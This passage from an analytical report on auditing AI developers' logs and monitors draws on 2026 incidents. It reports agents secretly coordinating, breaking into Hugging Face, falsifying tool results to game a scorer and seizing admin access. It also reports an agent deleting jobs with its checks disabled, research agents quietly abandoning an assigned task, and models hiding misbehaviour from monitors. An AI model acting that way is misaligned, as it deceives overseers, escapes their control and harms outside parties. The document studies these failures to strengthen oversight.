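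An agent's written reasoning can be unusually frank, but a verifier who relies on it to settle the unclear cases may trust it too much, as Anthropic did. In July 2026, Anthropic explained several break-ins during its cyber evaluations by saying that Claude had mistaken the real internet for a simulation. It revised this explanation in September, according to noze's *Anthropic corrects the diagnosis on its cyber incidents*. Claude's reasoning had been biased towards concluding that it was in a simulation, despite considerable evidence against this, and the company conceded that it shouldn't have inferred so much about Claude's beliefs from Claude's own statements.

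Anthropic's researchers used the model as well as the log to reach the new diagnosis. They resampled the transcripts, running the model again from points in the recorded session to see what else it might have done, and questioned the model outside the original setting. A verifier would need the same checkpoint to do this, and could use the trusted copy of the weights that recomputation requires.

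The agent may also be mistaken because someone misled it. A researcher can falsely tell an agent that an experiment is for a spam filter, and the agent will repeat this in its reasoning in good faith. The log would then be an accurate record of the session that contains a false purpose for the experiment. Comparing the stated purpose with the data, the size of the training job and the later use of the code would be more informative than rereading the reasoning.

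AI models that review transcripts can be misled by the same explanations. METR relied heavily on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to examine transcripts from the July 2026 attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face. The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* reports that Hjalmar Wijk, METR's chief scientist, said the agents' reasoning often swayed this analysis, which he called "very credulous". Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) reports that METR found models unreliable for this kind of investigation, but that reading everything by hand would have been "completely infeasible" in the time available. METR also wasn't confident that it would have noticed if the model had lied in its analysis.

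A verifier could measure this weakness before relying on an AI reader. Testers would add restricted sessions to a log, some described honestly and some with innocent cover stories, and count how many of each the reader flagged. They should also try readers from a different developer, which are less likely to share the blind spots of the agents they check, though this means giving a competitor's model access to the developer's research.

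#### When the reasoning is missing or unreadable

A monitor can examine reasoning only if the gateway or the scaffold keeps it. Some logs contain only the final answer and a count of reasoning tokens, which would omit a large part of what an agent like Codex writes. A verifier should specify that completion records must include the reasoning. When an agent calls another company's model, the developer may never receive the reasoning and so can't log it.

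For now, the reasoning that a developer keeps is usually worth reading. METR concluded in its *Progress Report* that the most advanced models it examined relied on reasoning in ordinary language for hard tasks. Their architecture prevented them from carrying out long chains of dependent steps without writing them down. But this holds only for tasks that need such chains. An agent can make a small code change with little or no written reasoning, and a project split into enough small changes might leave no explanation of the whole. A model with a different architecture might do more of its reasoning in internal values that nobody can read.

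Training can make readable reasoning less reliable too. If a developer penalises a model whenever a monitor flags its reasoning, the model may learn to write reasoning that the monitor accepts while behaving as before. Anthropic modified a monitor for its reinforcement-learning environments to avoid giving the model an incentive to evade it. A verifier who relies on agents' reasoning would need to know whether the developer had used the monitor's results in training, and the gateway records would not include that information.

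## Incident reports: what the records showed and where they failed

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had transcripts of the agents' sessions, and Hugging Face had its own evidence of the intrusion. Investigators from METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, later used OpenAI's records to work out what the agents had done. Their investigation is a rare test of how much outsiders can reconstruct from a developer's records, though OpenAI cooperated, which a verifier can't count on.

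### The warnings before the attack

The agents were taking a test called ExploitGym, in which each agent must break into a piece of software through one specified flaw. Some of the tasks were probably impossible. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) notes that no model has ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks. OpenAI intended the agents to work separately and without internet access, but they could all reach an internal server that supplied software packages. Agents, usually ones with impossible tasks, began using this server to leave each other messages and get onto the internet.

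Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that roughly 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Most were apparently looking for clues about ExploitGym's automated scorer, which they hoped to fool.

OpenAI had seen signs of this behaviour weeks earlier. On 12 May, an agent in training left the first message on the package server, asking for a missing file. In late May, an internal team noticed an agent using the message board and also noticed cases of forbidden internet access. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert about scanning inside the research network. Staff traced the alert to an ExploitGym run and found that the agents were using the package server as a message board, but the on-call team advised that the run didn't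 need to stop.

A week later, the agents' traffic crashed the server. Responders discovered that agents had gained administrator access, so they rebuilt the server and blocked the weaknesses they knew about. OpenAI resumed its cyber evaluations on 7 July, and by the next day agents had found new ways to exchange messages and reach the internet. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet know that the message board existed or why it mattered.

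More logging would not have helped on 27 June, because staff had already found the message board but misjudged how serious it was. A verifier should therefore ask to see a developer's alerts and what staff decided about each one, as well as the logs.

Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI contacted the company on 17 July, but only as a customer worried about its own data. On 19 July, a separate security alert led OpenAI to start shutting down its ExploitGym runs. On 20 July, its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored in an outside account. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials, and its own investigation had found the same outside account and the name of OpenAI's package server. The two companies connected the intrusion to OpenAI's runs by comparing evidence, nine days after the agents first ran commands on Hugging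 Face's servers.

### Reconstructing events from incomplete transcripts

The three outside investigators worked at OpenAI for a total of six days over three visits. They could request data but couldn't search OpenAI's systems themselves, and they had no access to the internal research model behind most of the attack. They relied on GPT-5.6 Sol agents for most of the reading, which used about $400,000 in free credits.

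At first, OpenAI supplied transcripts that it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. To find out how much was missing, the investigators drew messages at random from a copy of the message board and tried to trace each one to the agent that wrote it.

| Visit | Transcripts available | Messages in the test | Messages traced |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29–31 July | About 80, later about 285 | No test | Unknown |
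| 5–6 August | About 285 | 15 about the attack | 3 at first; 6 in a later search by OpenAI |
| 15–16 August | About 1,300 | 100 of all kinds | 99 to an agent in the set, 93 of them to the exact action |

Fifteen messages are too few for a precise estimate, since tracing 3 of 15 is consistent with a true share from about 4 to 48 percent. OpenAI repeated the test with around 300 messages about the attack and estimated that the transcripts held roughly 30 percent of the relevant activity. It then used a much simpler search, for ExploitGym sessions that mentioned the message board, and supplied 1,196 transcripts, some of which were already in the first set. Wijk and colleagues estimate that the combined set covers a bit over 90 percent of the activity on the board.

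The extra transcripts changed the findings. The investigators learned only on the third visit that agents had successfully falsified tool results. A search for signs of an intrusion tends to return what the searcher already suspects, so a verifier would do better to request every record that meets a simple condition, even if many are irrelevant.

The same test could measure a gateway's coverage. A verifier could pick training jobs at random from the system that assigns accelerators, set aside those launched by people, and look for the model call that launched each of the rest. But the test can reveal a gap only if the missing activity appears in the second record. The investigators' sample, for example, could not have included an agent that never posted on the message board. OpenAI also supplied both sets of records, and a dishonest developer in its position could have removed the same agents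 from each.

Even the final transcripts were incomplete. Each agent ran its tools in a container, an isolated environment on a shared machine, and container resets erased the records of an estimated 3 to 4 percent of the agents' activity. Some transcripts also ended early. The transcripts included approximate start and end times for sessions but no times for single actions, so the investigators estimated those times and checked their method against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved. A gateway that logged each call as it arrived would have recorded the times, and its records should survive a container reset.

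### True records of false tool results

At least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts, or about 7 percent, contain tool results that agents had falsified. The agents wrongly believed that ExploitGym's scorer would read their transcripts, and wanted to make a cheat look like a legitimate solution. In one test, a command that should have printed "REAL" returned "SPOOFTEST". Eventually the agents could make a transcript show one command while the computer ran another.

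All the cases Wijk and colleagues found were small, obvious tests. The true share is probably somewhat higher, because their AI classifier missed several cases they found by other means, and subtler falsification would have been harder to spot.

OpenAI gives a different impression, reporting that none of the attempts it observed to manipulate tool records "affected the logs that our graders or monitors ultimately see". Both statements might be true if OpenAI meant that no agent had altered an entry after it was written, since the falsified results were already false when they entered the transcript. Wijk and colleagues don't address the difference because they had not seen OpenAI's report before both reports came out on 26 August.

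A gateway would have the same weakness. It would record the command the model wrote, then the next prompt, which would include whatever result came back. Both records would accurately show what the model wrote and received. Recomputation would confirm the completion, and a commitment would prove that nobody had edited the record since, but neither would reveal that a different command had run.

In the invented autoresearch records, the agent appeared to halve the learning rate and get a score of 1.234. If the tool results were falsified, those records could look the same even though the accelerator had trained a different model. A developer could also do this itself by writing a scaffold that runs something other than what the agent requested. The agent might then do restricted work that leaves no sign in its transcript.

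When agents falsify the results themselves, the transcript usually contains clues. The agents had to take visible steps to set up the deception, so someone reading the whole session could find the point after which the results became unreliable. They also discussed the deception openly in their reasoning. At least 20 percent of the agents expressed a clear interest in tampering with their transcripts, but they showed little interest in disguising their reasoning. Wijk and colleagues suggest this may be because OpenAI tries not to train on its models' reasoning. A verifier who sampled isolated calls could easily miss both the setup steps and the reasoning about the deception.

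Agents may not stay so frank. *Anthropic's AI Risk Report*, a commentary on the blog yage.ai, reports that the scoring system in some of Anthropic's training runs accidentally received the models' reasoning. The leak was most common for Claude Mythos Preview, at up to 5.1 percent in the affected training. That model was also noticeably better at hiding misbehaviour from monitors that could read its reasoning, though one model is weak evidence that the leak was the cause.

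The most direct check on a tool result is a record that the agent can't reach, such as the network logs or the accelerator's job history. Many of the agents edited log files inside their containers, but this didn't affect the transcripts, which came from a separate logging mechanism. The investigators found no case before 13 July of an agent changing an earlier transcript entry.

Wijk and colleagues are less sure about what happened afterwards. By 19 July, agents had gained much wider control of OpenAI's infrastructure, and OpenAI copied the message board only the next day. The researchers think it unlikely that agents had altered the board, but they can't rule it out. Cryptographic commitments sent to an outside party as the messages were written would have made any later change detectable.

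### Who set the terms

OpenAI controlled much of what the investigators could examine and publish. It chose the dates the investigation covered, could redact any non-public information from their report, and limited them to thirty verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning. OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions about the agents' behaviour. Six resembled questions that METR had proposed for such investigations, and OpenAI asked for the seventh, on whether the test itself had contributed to the misbehaviour.

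The agreement excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, OpenAI's own investigation, and whether the attack was part of a wider pattern. As a result, the public has only OpenAI's account of why the run continued after 27 June.

Wijk and colleagues describe these limits in detail. They state that, except where their report notes otherwise, OpenAI redacted nothing else important to their conclusions. They accepted the API credits but no payment. They also acknowledge that their wish not to discourage other developers from inviting investigators in affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions, though they stand by their findings.

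The restrictions probably had little effect on the account of what the agents did between 8 and 13 July, because the investigators could check the transcripts against the message board and OpenAI kept supplying more data. They had a much larger effect on what outsiders could learn about the company. A verifier checking compliance with limits on research would care at least as much about the company as about the agents, and would need the power to choose its own questions.

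### OpenAI's changes to monitoring

OpenAI's monitoring of agents' reasoning had focused on internal coding work. The attack came from an evaluation, and evaluations are among the kinds of inference that can most easily bypass a gateway. OpenAI has since extended this monitoring to evaluations and reinforcement learning for its frontier models, and aims to cover every workload in which a model can use tools.

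OpenAI also aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity, and the most severe alerts page someone at any hour. If responders can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. The company is building tools to stop evaluations across the company, and to stop them automatically if nobody answers. Other additions include sensors on individual machines and decoys that raise an alarm when an agent touches them.

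OpenAI claims that its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible, given how openly the agents discussed their plans, but OpenAI developed the monitoring after learning what to look for. The new rule on pausing may matter more than the improved detection, because it would have required the staff who handled the June alert to have proof that the alert was false before they let the run continue.

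### Keeping conversations without reading them

Between May 2025 and April 2026, Anthropic's biological-weapons classifiers missed 133 million contractor exchanges on the platforms that the company uses to collect human feedback. One setting there had turned off both the blocking and the record of flagged exchanges. Around 50,000 people had access, and outside vendors rather than Anthropic had vetted them, according to The Next Web.

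Anthropic still had the conversations, so it used a later model, Claude Sonnet 5, to check everything the people had typed. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from exercises in which people tried to get harmful answers. Staff read the remaining 62, plus 30 chosen at random from the exercises. They found a handful of conversations with possible harmful uses but no clearly concerning misuse.

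This is reassuring, but The Next Web doesn't estimate how many harmful conversations Sonnet 5 might have missed. Anthropic could review the conversations only because it had kept the text.

The problem went unnoticed for eleven months even though the conversations were stored. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report didn't consider the feedback platforms, and Anthropic later raised its rating of that period's risk from "very low" to "low". An auditor who checked only the systems covered in that report would also have missed the problem.

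*Anthropic's AI Risk Report* describes a smaller case, in which Anthropic asked a group of Claude agents doing AI research to find training data that looked harmless to monitors but would make a model misbehave. One agent became uneasy about the task, decided to stop looking for new methods, and wrote this in the notebook the agents shared. Others followed its example. The automated scores continued to look normal, and three days passed before someone wondered why progress was slow and opened the notebook.

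The agents had recorded their decision in plain language, and anyone who read the notebook on the first day would have found it. A gateway log can easily go unread in the same way, and it can be much larger. Similarly, OpenAI learned only after the attack, from reviewing its records of past training runs, that serious unauthorised communication between agents had risen sharply over one run.

An agent at Anthropic deleted a large number of jobs while running with its permission checks turned off and outside the company's offline monitoring. Anthropic couldn't determine what the agent had intended, because the logs that might have explained its actions didn't exist. Reviewing logs late could still help with the classifier gap and the notebook, but not with this session.

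A verifier should therefore ask about storage and review separately. It needs to know which calls the developer keeps and for how long, and what share of those calls a person or a model has read, how soon, and for what purpose. The developer should also use separate settings for blocking and recording calls, so that turning off one doesn't turn off the other.

### What the known cases leave out

None of these cases shows how often records fail. The 7 percent figure, for example, covers agents that used the message board in an evaluation with many impossible tasks. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, and most never joined the board. The rate could be close to zero among ordinary research agents, or higher in a setting that rewards falsified results more.

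The Anthropic cases can't be used to estimate a failure rate either, because they include only failures that someone noticed. Anthropic concluded from the classifier gap that similar unknown problems were more likely. *Anthropic's AI Risk Report* recommends a better way to measure failure in monitors: feed them known violations at intervals and see whether they respond. A verifier could test a gateway similarly by making calls from different parts of the company and counting how many appear in the log.

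Public reports also depend on what companies choose to disclose. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi formed a moderately positive view of Anthropic, but only on the assumption that it wasn't "silently omitting the worst of it", which outsiders have little way to test.

The cases are even less informative about a developer that wants to hide restricted research. OpenAI's agents were mostly trying to fool an automated scorer, and the investigators found only rare, weak signs of attempts to hide from people. With full administrator access and months to prepare, a company's leaders could falsify several sets of records at once. When outsiders found gaps in the transcripts, OpenAI supplied more transcripts, but a dishonest developer could blame the gaps on a reset or refuse to supply more.

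Hugging Face noticed the intrusion, kept evidence and disclosed the attack before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible. If restricted research ran on a developer's own chips, no outside company would have evidence to compare with the developer's records.
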